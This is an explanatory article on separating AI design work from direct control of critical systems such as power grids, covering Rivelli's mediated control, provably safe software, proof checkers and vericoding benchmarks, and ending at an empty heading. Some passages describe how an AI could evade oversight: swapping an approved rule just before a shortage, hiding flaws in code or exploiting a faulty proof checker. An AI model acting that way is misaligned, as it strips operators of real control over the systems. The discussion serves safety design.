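# Separating AI design from direct control of critical systems

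## What it means to separate design from control

Under design-control separation, an artificial intelligence (AI) designs a procedure for running a system but does not operate the system itself. Its proponents have in mind critical systems, whose failure endangers many people or an essential service, such as power grids, air traffic control and benefit payments. The AI produces a program or a written set of rules, and people examine it and decide whether to adopt it. If they do, an ordinary computer runs the program, or staff are required to follow the rules exactly. Under direct control, by contrast, an AI model chooses the system's actions as it runs, with no fixed procedure or human decision in between.

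The idea grows out of the checklists and standard procedures that hospitals, airlines and nuclear plants make their staff follow because people tire, forget steps and misjudge under stress. Rivelli (2025), in *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, finds it paradoxical to now hand such systems to large language models, the models behind current chatbots. These models typically draw each next word from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers, and some of the answers are confidently false. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance that the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) wrote with seven partner bodies, also advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. Separating design from control is one way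 to use the models' inventiveness despite these problems, by limiting them to design work.

### A grid that is 120 MW short

A hypothetical example illustrates the difference. A power station fails, leaving a regional grid 120 megawatts (MW) short of demand. If demand does not fall quickly, the frequency of the supply keeps dropping and more generators switch off automatically. The grid can disconnect feeders, the lines that carry power to particular districts. Feeders A, B and C carry 50, 40 and 60 MW respectively. Feeder H carries 30 MW and serves a hospital.

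Suppose an AI wrote the following rule last year and the grid's managers adopted it: disconnect A, then B, then C, stopping as soon as the disconnected load covers the shortage, and never disconnect the hospital (H). Today the grid is 120 MW short, and it follows the rule without any involvement from the AI. Disconnecting A yields 50 MW, A and B together 90 MW, and all three 150 MW, so the grid disconnects all three. That is 30 MW more than it needed to shed, but the hospital keeps its power.

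Suppose instead that an AI model reads the instruments and picks feeders on the spot. It may well pick A, B and C too. But A, B and H add up to exactly 120 MW, so a model that minimizes the disconnected load might pick those instead. That might turn out fine if the hospital has good backup generators. But nobody could have worked out beforehand which set the model would choose, whereas anyone can work out by hand what the rule will do.

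Real grids have long used rules like this, in a technique called underfrequency load shedding. The example simplifies the trigger, since real relays respond to falling frequency rather than to a shortage in megawatts. In North America, NERC's reliability standard *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* has planning coordinators establish the programme, while other companies own and operate the equipment that carries it out. Design and operation are already separate there, and the only new element in the example is that an AI does the design.

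The clause about H also matters. On 9 August 2019, Britain lost several generators after a lightning strike, and within 80 seconds automatic equipment had disconnected 1.1 million customers. E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019*, the official report, records that all of them had power again within 45 minutes. But the equipment had also cut off two hospitals, Newcastle airport and some railway signalling, according to Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?*, a trade account of the findings.

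### Six stages in the life of a procedure

Every such rule passes through six stages, whoever writes it. The table follows the load-shedding rule through them.

| Stage | On the example grid | Who does it under separation |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Keep the grid running with the least harm to customers | People |
| Writing the specification | "Cover any shortage up to 150 MW; never disconnect H" | People settle it; an AI may help to draft it |
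| Designing | Find the order A, B, C and the stopping rule | The AI |
| Checking | Prove or test that the rule meets the specification | Independent tools and human reviewers |
| Deciding to deploy | Adopt the rule, send it back or reject it | People with the authority to do so |
| Operating | Disconnect the feeders | Ordinary computers, or staff bound by the rule |

Only the design stage is entirely the AI's job. The boundary is least clear at the specification and checking stages, because an AI can help with both. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) would let large general-purpose models extract requirements from documents and propose specifications for systems such as self-driving vehicles and drones. They call the models assistants, not trusted authorities, and want an independent check wherever engineers can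 state precisely what would count as correct.

The deployment decision matters too, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control*. They explain that in ordinary factory automation, engineers select a controller, install and wire it, program it, test the program in simulation, and then tune it on site. They propose giving the whole sequence to AI agents. In their demonstration, an agent running on the DeepSeek V4 model received a written description of a sorting line, with three coloured lights standing in for the conveyor motor, the sensor and the robot arm. The agent wrote the control program, installed it on a small computer and started it, without human intervention after the first instruction. Liu and colleagues call the AI an "autonomous control architect" because fixed logic, not the model, drives the machinery.

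That description is accurate, at least for the simpler of their two cases. (In the other, a vision model identifies the products while the line runs.) But they also want the agent to regenerate the program whenever requirements change. On the grid, an AI with permission to replace the shedding rule at any moment could install "disconnect A, B and H" one second before a shortage and restore the old rule a second later. Each version would be a fixed procedure, but the AI would still have chosen the feeders in real time. So a fixed program does not by itself prevent the AI from controlling the system. Someone other than the AI has to decide which program runs, and the AI must not be able to replace it afterwards.

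### The technical vocabulary

A *deterministic procedure* is a program or written rule set that always gives the same output for the same input and internal state. If the load-shedding rule receives a shortage of 120 MW while all feeders are connected, it always disconnects A, B and C. Determinism guarantees only predictability. UKERC's *What happened on August 9th* recounts that on that day in 2019, equipment on two types of train shut down when the frequency fell to 49.0 hertz. On a number of these trains, the equipment stayed locked until a technician arrived with a laptop, and the trains blocked key routes for hours.

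A *specification* is a precise statement of what a procedure must and must not do. For the example grid it has two clauses: the disconnected load must cover any shortage up to 150 MW, and H must stay connected. The limit is 150 MW because A, B and C together carry no more than that. If the shortage is 160 MW, no design can both cover it and keep the hospital connected, so someone has to say which matters more.

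*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof, checked by machine, that a procedure meets its specification in every case the specification covers. The proof here is short. A is enough for a shortage of up to 50 MW, A and B are enough for up to 90 MW, all three are enough for up to 150 MW, and H is not on the list. The proof covers all of these shortages, while testing would have tried only some of them. Much larger programs have been verified in the same way. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) cites seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification.

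A *proof checker* is a small trusted program that tests whether a proof is valid, whoever or whatever wrote it. If the AI delivers a proof along with its shedding rule, the grid's engineers can run the checker instead of trusting the AI's word. Without a checker, it would be hard to accept safety-critical designs from a source that nobody fully trusts. Proof checkers are also the basis of *vericoding*, in which an AI writes both a program and the proof that it meets a given specification.

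The scope of the proof depends on a *world model*, a mathematical description of the environment in which the procedure will act. Russell and colleagues give the general form of a verification theorem: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. For the grid, φ includes the statement that A carries 50 MW, B 40 MW and C 60 MW. Suppose that by midday the rooftop solar panels on C produce more than its customers use, so that C feeds 10 MW into the grid. If the grid is again 120 MW short, the rule disconnects all three feeders and gains 50 + 40 − 10 = 80 MW. The grid is still 40 MW short, whereas stopping at B would have left it only 30 MW short. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover this case because its assumption about C is now false.

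South Australia has faced this problem. Its Office of the Technical Regulator's *Emergency Standards* require certain relays to disconnect a circuit only if it is a net load, and ESIG's *Distributed PV Integration* describes this upgrade as a prerequisite for any other improvement to load shedding in the state. AEMO's *Adapting and managing Under Frequency Load Shedding at times of low demand* notes that in May 2021 the market operator and the local network company introduced automatic disarming of circuits whose flow has reversed.

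A verified design can also fail when φ holds if ψ is wrong. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. A similar error on the grid would be a specification that protects the hospital on H but omits a dialysis clinic on B. No proof can reveal that omission, because a proof checks the rule only against the specification, not against what people wanted.

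A *runtime monitor* is a program that watches a running system and raises an alarm or switches to a fallback when its assumptions fail. On the grid, it would compare the measured flow on each feeder with the flow in the world model, detect that the flow on C is reversed, take C off the list and alert the control room. The South Australian disarming is a simple version of this.

A *learned controller* is a controller, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. Engineers could train one on thousands of simulated shortages until it chose feeders well. It would be deterministic with its randomness switched off, but an inspector would still find no line that reads "never H" among its millions of numerical weights. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of large models in robots, draws the same contrast between classical controllers,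 which work with variables that engineers can interpret, and these models, whose internal representations often relate only indirectly to the physical state. A network that an AI trained, and that people then froze, examined and approved, is in one sense a finished design, but people dispute whether it should count as one.

### Advice, live approval and filters

Separation is easy to confuse with other arrangements that keep an AI at some distance from the controls. One way to tell them apart is to imagine switching the AI off the day after it delivers its work. Under separation, a power grid would still shed load correctly, because the rule the AI designed is already in the relays.

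An AI that only gives advice fails this test. It would tell the control room to disconnect A, B and C, a person would decide whether to do it, and the control room would have to ask again at the next shortage. The agencies' guidance treats such passive systems as the less serious case and suggests putting their recommendations through a plant's existing change-management process. If that process turns a recommendation into a standing rule, the advice has in effect become a design, so the line between advice and design is not sharp.

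Having a person approve each live action keeps the AI in the loop at every moment and forces the person to decide quickly. In Britain in 2019, an approver would have had less than 80 seconds after the lightning strike. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, but they also warn that problems with such systems can escalate before operators notice them. Managers who adopt a load-shedding rule have weeks to decide, and can test it against every fault of the past twenty years. Their disadvantage is that they have to imagine the cases the rule will face, while an approver sees the real one.

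A rule-based filter lets the AI act and blocks what the rules forbid. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a typical version, often called a shield. Before deployment, engineers identify the situations in which they can prove that a learned controller behaves safely. In those situations, the controller's actions go straight through. In all others, the shield replaces any unsafe action the controller proposes with a certified safe one. A grid filter that blocked any command to disconnect H would protect the hospital as well as the written rule does, but every action the filter allowed would still depend on what the model chose at that moment. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, generalise this arrangement into a probabilistic layer that does the work and a deterministic layer that governs it. Under separation, by contrast, the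 probabilistic model finishes its work first and is then removed, and the system that runs afterwards is deterministic.

Proponents of separation differ on how strict it has to be. Rivelli, who calls his version mediated control, wants AI to write rules that public bodies then adopt. Supporters of vericoding want formally verified software in place of neural networks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists a closely related aim, "verifiable program synthesis", among its research programmes. It also lists world models with formal guarantees, and some researchers who rely on these would accept even a learned controller if it came with a certificate of safety. Others envisage AI supplying designs to human organisations, which choose among them. Critics expect any such separation to break down, an argument that goes back to an older debate over "tool AI"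 that answers questions but does not act. The two sides disagree about whether people can really check what an AI has designed, whether fixed procedures are good enough for the systems in question, whether people will still make the decisions left to them in more than name, and whether competition will erode the separation.

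## A proposal that AI write the rules and public bodies adopt them

Luca Rivelli is a philosopher of science affiliated with the University of Padua. He also worked as a freelance programmer for more than a decade, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025). In *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, Rivelli proposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) deliver "solutions, not actions". AGI means AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. The "singularity" is a hypothetical period in which such systems keep improving themselves and transform society, perhaps disastrously.

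The paper contains no experiment and has had no expert review, so the proposal depends entirely on its reasoning. Rivelli says that mediated control is "perhaps best considered a thought experiment, or at most, a very general guideline". He posted the paper on 6 March 2025 to an online repository for the philosophy of science, which still listed it as a preprint that December (PhilSci Archive, 2025). No journal version or published reply seems to have appeared since.

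### The argument from checklists

Rivelli accepts the familiar point that checklists guard against tiredness and forgetfulness, but he also thinks the brain itself works with probabilities. He draws on predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensations and corrects the guesses, and on evidence that neurons fire irregularly. Language models also work by statistical inference, so on his account neither people nor language models are guaranteed to apply a rule the same way every time. Safety-critical work has moved over decades from human judgement to fixed procedures, and handing it to language models would undo that progress.

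He fears the result would be "whimsical" government. If a benefits office replaced its eligibility rules with a chatbot, most decisions might look sensible, but two applicants with identical papers could get different answers, and the office could point to no rule that explained why.

Rivelli admits that few people openly advocate this. He names Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) as a work in which AI outgrows human government, but concedes that Kurzweil does not always call for people to give up control and that AI safety researchers certainly don't. He is arguing against a more diffuse enthusiasm that he thinks could still influence decision-makers.

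The history of checklists supports a narrower conclusion than the one Rivelli draws. A checklist covers only part of a job. Pilots run through one before take-off, but still use their judgement about whether to fly around a storm. If a language model took over that decision, one fallible judge would replace another, and whether that was a mistake would depend on which of them erred more often. Nothing would be reversed, because no fixed procedure was making the decision before. In load shedding, however, relays have long followed fixed rules, so replacing them with a language model would give up something that works. Rivelli's premise is strongest for systems of that kind.

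### Who does what

Rivelli divides the work between an AI, the algorithms it writes, a human decision, and the computers or people that carry the algorithms out.

Rivelli calls the AI a "meta-programmer" because he expects it to devise general methods as well as particular programs. On the example grid, an ordinary programmer would write the rule "disconnect A, then B, then C". A meta-programmer could write a program that turns any region's list of feeders into a shedding rule for that region. He considers the randomness of language models an advantage at this stage because it makes them more inventive. A bad idea also does little harm at this stage, since reviewers can discard it before it reaches a relay.

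The AI must hand over deterministic rules. These can be a program in a standard programming language, or a written procedure precise enough for people to execute as a computer would.

People then decide whether and how to use it. In a working democracy, Rivelli would give this decision to elected bodies or even to a referendum, depending on the country's constitution. The AI may offer several solutions. For the grid, these might be the fixed order A, B, C and a rotation that starts with whichever feeder has gone longest without a cut. Both rules keep the hospital connected, but under the fixed order the households on A lose power in every shortage. A parliament has a better claim than the grid's engineers to decide whether that is fair, because fairness is not an engineering question. Rivelli allows AI to assist with the decision. He acknowledges that his scheme leaves open who controls the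 prompts that tell the AI what to design, though he sees this as a new case of the old problem of who holds power.

Ordinary computers run the adopted programs. Where full automation isn't feasible, staff act as what Rivelli calls "human computers". This option fits poorly with his premise that people are unreliable because their brains are probabilistic, since a clerk with a deterministic rule would still misapply it now and then. The rule is still useful because a supervisor can check the clerk's decision against it and see the mistake.

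### Conditions on the code

When an AI writes an algorithm, Rivelli wants the code to be modular, to come with the reasons behind it, and to be constantly monitored as it runs.

Modular code consists of self-contained parts with clear connections between them, arranged in levels. The load-shedding program could have one module that reads the flow on each feeder, another that picks feeders and a third that sends the commands. Engineers could test the second module alone by giving it made-up flows. If rooftop solar panels later reversed the flow on feeder C, they could replace only the first module. Reviewers could also understand the whole program from a three-box diagram before reading any code.

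Rivelli's earlier research may explain why he cares about this. According to his abstracts on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, he has argued that detecting the modules in an existing network is sometimes computationally intractable. If that is also true of programs, reviewers may be unable to divide finished code into modules, so the AI would have to write it in modules from the start.

Rivelli would also require the AI to explain its code, with comments on each module and further comments that relate the module to the purpose of the whole system. For the grid, these would explain why A comes before B and how that order helps keep the supply running. If the program is still too complex to follow, experts could question the AI about it. Both the comments and the answers come from a language model, so they may not match the code. For example, a comment could read "H is excluded" above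 code that does not exclude it. Comments can help a reviewer find the relevant line, but the reviewer still has to check that line.

Finally, Rivelli wants runtime monitoring, first in simulation and then in service, with agreed procedures for fixing any problems found. In *AIMED* (2025), a follow-up preprint on ethical guidelines, Rivelli makes monitoring the results a binding duty for whoever adopts a procedure. They must also revise or revoke the procedure if its results depart from the expectations that justified it.

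He proposes further safeguards against faulty code and against an AI that tries to deceive, including formally verifying the most critical parts and training the AI mainly on technical material.

### Systems of necessity and domains of freedom

In reply to the worry that his scheme would produce a technocracy, Rivelli separates "systems of necessity" from "domains of freedom". AI-designed algorithms could govern the systems of necessity, which include critical infrastructure, essential services and other areas that need a lot of coordination and reliability. Creative work, personal expression, social life and culture belong to the domains of freedom, which he would shield from algorithmic control.

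The distinction draws on the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Instrumental rationality means finding the best means to a given end, which algorithms do well. Communicative rationality is how people decide, through discussion, what their ends should be, and Rivelli thinks algorithms are much less suited to that.

Load shedding can involve both questions of means and questions of ends. Finding a set of feeders that covers a 120 MW shortage is a question of means, while deciding whether a dialysis clinic deserves the same protection as a hospital is a question of ends. Rivelli's scheme can handle questions of ends if people settle them in the specification, before the AI starts designing. It cannot handle them if the AI settles them in the code without people noticing.

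Rivelli would let language models help with art and other creative work, where they control nothing critical. But he notes that they can also produce fake news and deepfakes, which a malevolent AI could use to influence the public decisions on which mediated control depends. He therefore wants some regulation of AI even in the domains of freedom.

### Language models can be deterministic

Rivelli's case against direct control relies heavily on the contrast between probabilistic models and deterministic algorithms. He grants that a language model is deterministic at the lowest level because it is a computer program. The randomness comes from a further step, which engineers can remove.

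Suppose a model has chosen feeders A and B and must name a third. It scores every possible next word and turns the scores into probabilities, say 90% for C and 10% for H, the hospital's feeder. A separate procedure then picks a word. If it samples from these probabilities, it will pick H about one time in ten. But engineers can set the "temperature", which controls how much the choice varies, to zero, so that the procedure always picks the most probable word, C.

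Even sampling need not make the output unpredictable, because computers usually draw random numbers from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same state. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, express this as Y = D(P(S), R), where S is the model's entire input, P(S) the probabilities it computes, D the procedure that picks words, R the state of the random number generator and Y the output. If the model, the input, D, R and the details of the arithmetic stay the same, so does Y.

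In practice the arithmetic often changes. Computers round after each step, so the order of an addition can affect the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size, which varies with load, affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, when two words have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, even at temperature zero. Willison (2025) quotes a finding by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that this variation in load is the main reason nearly all language model services give inconsistent answers.

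The lab also showed how to fix it, by making the order of the additions independent of the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that a small open model, Qwen3-8B, then gave bit-for-bit identical outputs in 1,000 runs. The fix reduced the system's throughput, the amount of text it can produce in a given time, by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later cut the loss to about 34%, although *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) points out that they measured performance with caching switched off. Caching saves time by reusing earlier computations, but it can also change the arithmetic. Because of slowdowns like these, *LLM-42* (2026) concluded that deterministic operation was largely confined to debugging and verification.

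That would be expensive for a commercial chatbot with millions of users, but a grid operator with its own computer and one question to answer could probably afford it. So engineers could build a language model that meets the definition of a deterministic procedure and connect it to the feeders. Rivelli would have no objection to such a model if randomness were the only problem.

A good objection would still remain, because exact repetition rarely matters on a grid. The next shortage might be 119 MW instead of 120 MW. The written rule disconnects A, B and C in both cases, and anyone can see that its choice changes only when the shortage passes 50 or 90 MW. The deterministic model might always choose A, B and C at 120 MW but A, B and H at 119 MW, and the engineers would find out only by trying 119 MW. Rivelli similarly observes in *AIMED* that slight changes in a model's input can produce disproportionately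 different responses.

### Deterministic programs can be unpredictable

The contrast also fails in the other direction. Rivelli concedes that some simple deterministic programs show *weak emergence*, meaning that nobody can tell what they will do without running them. His example is the elementary cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets the colours of all the cells at once at each step.

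In the automaton known as Rule 30, the next colour of a cell depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. If its left neighbour is white, the cell turns black whenever it or its right neighbour is black. If its left neighbour is black, the cell turns black only when it and its right neighbour are both white. Starting from one black cell, with # for black and a dot for white, the first steps are:

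```
step 0   ....#....
step 1   ...###...
step 2   ..##..#..
step 3   .##.####.
step 4   ##..#...#
```

The middle cell's successive colours are black, black, white, black, black. Stephen Wolfram, whose 2002 book on such programs Rivelli cites, found no way to work out its colour at step 1,000 without going through all the earlier steps. Some other rules are easy to predict. If a cell turns black whenever it or either neighbour is black, there are 2n + 1 black cells after n steps, so there are 2,001 after 1,000 steps.

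Rivelli sees that this threatens his argument, since he took control away from the language model to get rid of unpredictability. His first remedy is to choose algorithms formally verified to be free of weak emergence. Where that isn't possible, he relies on testing and runtime monitoring.

The first remedy is stricter than safety requires. To show that a program isn't weakly emergent, someone has to find a shortcut like 2n + 1, and a useful program for a large grid may not have one. But important facts about a program can be proved without predicting everything it does. In Rule 30, for example, the white cell just beyond the left end of the pattern has a white cell to its left and a black one to its right, so it always turns black. The cell just beyond the right end has a black cell to its left and a white one to its right, so it turns black too. Cells further out have only white neighbours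 and stay white. The pattern therefore grows by exactly one cell at each end per step, so we can tell without running the program that the cell 1,001 places from the middle must be white at step 1,000.

A grid program can work the same way. It might choose among A, B and C using a calculation too intricate for any engineer to anticipate. But if the module that sends the commands cannot address H, the engineers can prove that the hospital will stay connected.

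### Checkability matters more than determinism

To see the difference, suppose the grid uses a lottery, disconnecting feeders A, B and C in random order until it has covered the shortage. In a 45 MW shortage, it might disconnect only A, or it might start with B, which carries only 40 MW, and need a second feeder. Nobody can predict which households will lose power, but the lottery can be proved to cover any shortage up to 150 MW and to spare the hospital, so it meets the specification as well as the fixed order does. Some people might prefer it because they consider it fairer. Rivelli's insistence on deterministic algorithms would exclude the lottery unless it used a pseudo-random generator with a known starting state, which would make it deterministic but no safer.

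| Procedure | Same output for the same input? | Can engineers prove beforehand that H stays connected? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order A, B, C | Yes | Yes |
| Lottery among A, B and C | No | Yes |
| Language model with all randomness removed | Yes | No |
| Language model that samples its answers | No | No |

The last column is the one that matters to the hospital. The two entries for language models reflect what current methods can prove about networks of that size, and engineers can sometimes prove more about small ones. Determinism is still useful, mostly because it makes checking easier. Engineers can repeat a test and get the same result, and if the wrong district loses power, investigators can rerun the program on the recorded readings and reproduce the decision.

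Rivelli moves towards this view in *AIMED*, which requires an AI's suggestions to take the form of a clear, stepwise procedure that people can rationally assess. Only people may verify the procedure, whereas the earlier paper let experts ask the AI for help in understanding its code. *AIMED* also widens the meaning of "deterministic" to include procedures that use probabilistic signals, as long as they have explicit thresholds, rules for escalation and a log. Rivelli explains that a language model differs from these procedures because it has no explicit decision flow that anyone could verify.

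Letting the written rules use a neural network's estimates makes the proposal more practical, but people can then prove less about what the rules will do. Suppose a network estimates the chance that a second power station will fail within a minute. The rule says to disconnect one more feeder from the list A, B, C if the estimate exceeds 70%, and to alert the control room if it is between 50% and 70%. The engineers can still prove that H stays connected, because H is not on the list and no estimate can add it. They cannot prove that the households on B will lose power only when necessary, because that depends on how accurate the network's estimates are.

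## Replacing neural networks with proved software

In *Provably safe systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) propose keeping neural networks out of the running system. Powerful networks would discover algorithms, AI would rewrite those algorithms as software with a mathematical proof attached, and only that software would run.

Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* (2025) offers an analogy. If the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio worked out a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to code it up and would then verify the code, rather than put him on board to steer.

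### Learning and running are different jobs

Neural networks can be trained step by step because a tiny change to one weight makes performance slightly better or worse. Ordinary programs can't be improved this way, since changing one character of a working program often breaks it. But this advantage ends with training, after which the network just carries out a computation. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that conventional software could do the same job on the same kind of chips, with no loss of performance. People could also reason about the software, whereas the inside of a language model looks "far too messy" to verify easily.

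Suppose engineers train a network on thousands of simulated shortages, letting it disconnect only feeders A, B and C, and it does better than the fixed order. For example, when the grid is 95 MW short, the fixed order disconnects all three feeders, which carry 150 MW, while the network disconnects only B and C, which carry 100 MW. An AI that studies the network might find that it always disconnects the combination that carries the least power while still covering the shortage. A short program can do the same by trying every combination of A, B and C. The grid can then run the program, and the engineers can delete the network.

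Tegmark and Omohundro describe two ways to make this translation. A language model could write out what it knows, as a physicist writes down how objects fall. Or a separate AI could examine a trained network's weights and work out the algorithm it uses, which is the aim of *mechanistic interpretability*.

### From specification to accepted program

A person starts by writing the specification. Let s be the shortage, D the set of feeders that the program disconnects, and L(X) the combined load on a set of feeders X, according to the meters. The example grid needs two properties:

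```
Hospital:  H is not in D.
Coverage:  If L(X) ≥ s for some combination X of A, B and C,
           then L(D) ≥ s.
```

Coverage means that the program must disconnect at least the shortage whenever A, B and C suffice.

The AI then writes the program and a proof that the program has both properties. For the least-load program, the proof is short. The program builds its combinations from A, B and C only, so H can't be in D. If some combination covers the shortage, the program finds one, because it tries all eight (including the empty one). It then chooses only among combinations that cover the shortage, so D covers it.

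Finally, a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. Suppose the AI had submitted a program that also considers disconnecting H. In a 120 MW shortage, this program disconnects A, B and H, which carry exactly 120 MW. Its proof would have to show that H is not in the set {A, B, H}, which no sequence of valid steps can do. The checker rejects the submission, however persuasive the AI's comments are, and the AI has to try again.

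An accepted proof also holds for every set of meter readings. With 20 feeders, each carrying any whole number of megawatts from 0 to 100, there would be more than 10⁴⁰ possible sets, far too many to test, but the argument above would be no longer than it is for three feeders. However, Coverage requires nothing when no combination of feeders is large enough, and a program that disconnects A, B and C in every shortage also has both properties.

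### Why a small program can check a clever one

In a formal proof, each line is either an accepted starting point or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. If there are ten moves worth considering at each step, a 20-step proof is one of 10²⁰ possible sequences. Finding it may take an enormous search, but checking it only requires looking at 20 lines.

The search also gets much easier if an AI can split it up, as Tegmark and Omohundro point out. Looking for two ten-step halves separately involves only 2 × 10¹⁰ sequences, five billion times fewer than looking for all twenty steps at once. Good programmers already divide large programs into parts and have an argument for why each part works, so an AI can often use the same divisions.

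Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof checker written in only 300 lines of Python. It checks proofs in the formal language Metamath, in time proportional to the length of the proof.

The checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the code or the proof, so no one has to trust the author. A brilliant but malicious AI could hide a flaw in a program and perhaps persuade a human reviewer to overlook it, but it can't make a false statement follow from true ones. It might, however, exploit an error in the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write the code and the proof but never the checker, which is only 300 lines long, so people can examine it far more thoroughly than the code or the proof.

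### Hardware that refuses unproved programs

A proof can protect the grid only if the grid's computers refuse to run programs without one. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want *proof-carrying code*, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a proof that it meets its specification. *Provably compliant hardware* would check the proof and run the program only if the proof is valid. They want this to become a global standard, starting with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories and later covering the chips that run advanced AI.

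On the grid, such hardware would limit what an AI could achieve by replacing one load-shedding rule with another at the last second. The relays would reject "disconnect A, B and H", but an AI with permission to install programs could still decide in real time whether A, B or C loses power. To prevent that, the hardware would also have to enforce rules about who may replace a program. Tegmark and Omohundro call such rules "provable meta-contracts" and give a voting procedure as an example.

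They admit that some components don't exist yet, and they list tamper detection and trustworthy sensors among the open problems. If someone made the meter on A show 80 MW instead of 50, the least-load program would respond to an 80 MW shortage by disconnecting only A, leaving the grid 30 MW short even though the program's proof is valid.

The paper's subtitle calls this approach "the only path to controllable AGI". The argument is that a computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AGI may find that way. This holds in principle, but the shortest proof for a large system could be too long for anyone to find, and the system would then be safe without anyone being able to show it. The argument supports Tegmark and Omohundro's weaker claim that only proof can *guarantee* safety.

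### What the vericoding benchmark measured

The proposal needs AI that can write programs and proofs together. In September 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, reported in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* how well nine off-the-shelf language models could do this. They assembled 12,504 formal specifications, of which 10,868 remained after quality checks. A model usually had five attempts at a task and received the error messages after each failure.

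The specifications are in three languages. Dafny is a programming language with built-in verification, and its automated solver fills in much of the proof. Verus does something similar for Rust, a language for fast, reliable software. Lean comes from mathematics, and its users supply more of the proof.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82% |
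| Verus/Rust | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 27% |

Tegmark quotes the figures in the last column. Pooling the models is reasonable because the checker discards the failures and the user needs only one success, but it makes the results look better than those of studies that test one model at a time. The Lean row leaves out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, which Bursuc and colleagues reported separately. Of those tasks, 41.8% were solved by at least one model.

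Most tasks require a single function, and a typical solution is fewer than 100 lines long. Many come from programming exercises or from the documentation of NumPy, a mathematical library. One of the 62 tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits and prove that the value of the result equals the sum of their values. At least one model solved 48% of these 62 tasks in Dafny, but only 5% in Verus. Longer solutions were more likely to fail. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated, so some of the proofs established something other than what the original task required.

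They also measured pure verification, where the program already exists and the AI only adds the hints that Dafny needs to prove it correct. On 782 such programs, success rose from 68% with a single model in June 2024 to 96% with several models pooled about a year later. The best single model reached 89%, so the rise between single models was 21 percentage points rather than 28.

The models scored highest in Dafny, whose solver is a large, complicated program that users have to trust. They scored lowest in Lean, where every proof is checked by a small core, closer to the 300 lines that Tegmark mentions. The models wrote the implementations easily but had trouble with the proofs. *VERINA* (Ye et al., 2026) found the same gap in OpenAI's o3, an older model. With one try per task, o3 wrote correct code 72.6% of the time but a successful proof only 4.9% of the time.

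### Harder tasks and larger programs in 2026

Success still depends heavily on the task. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) tested models on 77 classical algorithms, with identical requirements in all three languages. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% of them in Dafny.

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gave the AI more chances to correct itself. It proposes a program with its proof, receives Dafny's error messages, keeps notes on what it has learned and tries again, up to 20 times. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, it completed the hints for 92.7% of the same 782 programs. On 250 programming competition problems, where it also had to write the program, it solved 56.4%, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. It solved 28% of the hardest 50 problems.

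Many of the proved programs were also too slow. Breen and colleagues ran the 127 programs their system produced for the easy and medium problems, and only 38 finished within the competition's time and memory limits. None of the other 89 failed by giving a wrong answer. The slowness was partly due to how Dafny translates programs into Python, but the specifications also didn't include any requirements for speed.

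The least-load program has the same weakness. It tries eight combinations for three feeders, but the number doubles with each extra feeder and passes a trillion at 40. The frequency could collapse long before the program finished, even if its answer satisfied both properties. A specification for a real grid would therefore need a time limit.

AI has also helped to verify software that people rely on. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes verifying code in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. AI agents wrote proofs on their own, and Lean's core checked them. The project covers 16,700 lines of Rust and takes 237,000 lines of Lean, about 14 for each line of Rust. Writing proofs of this length by hand would be very expensive.

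Other projects have started from older software. *signal shot pre launch*, a presentation by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes how a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted the compression library zlib to Lean. The AI then proved that decompression always recovers the original data, for files of up to about a gigabyte. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents moved a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks. This was easier than verifying a compiler for the first time because the agents had the existing one as a model.

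### The verification of Signal

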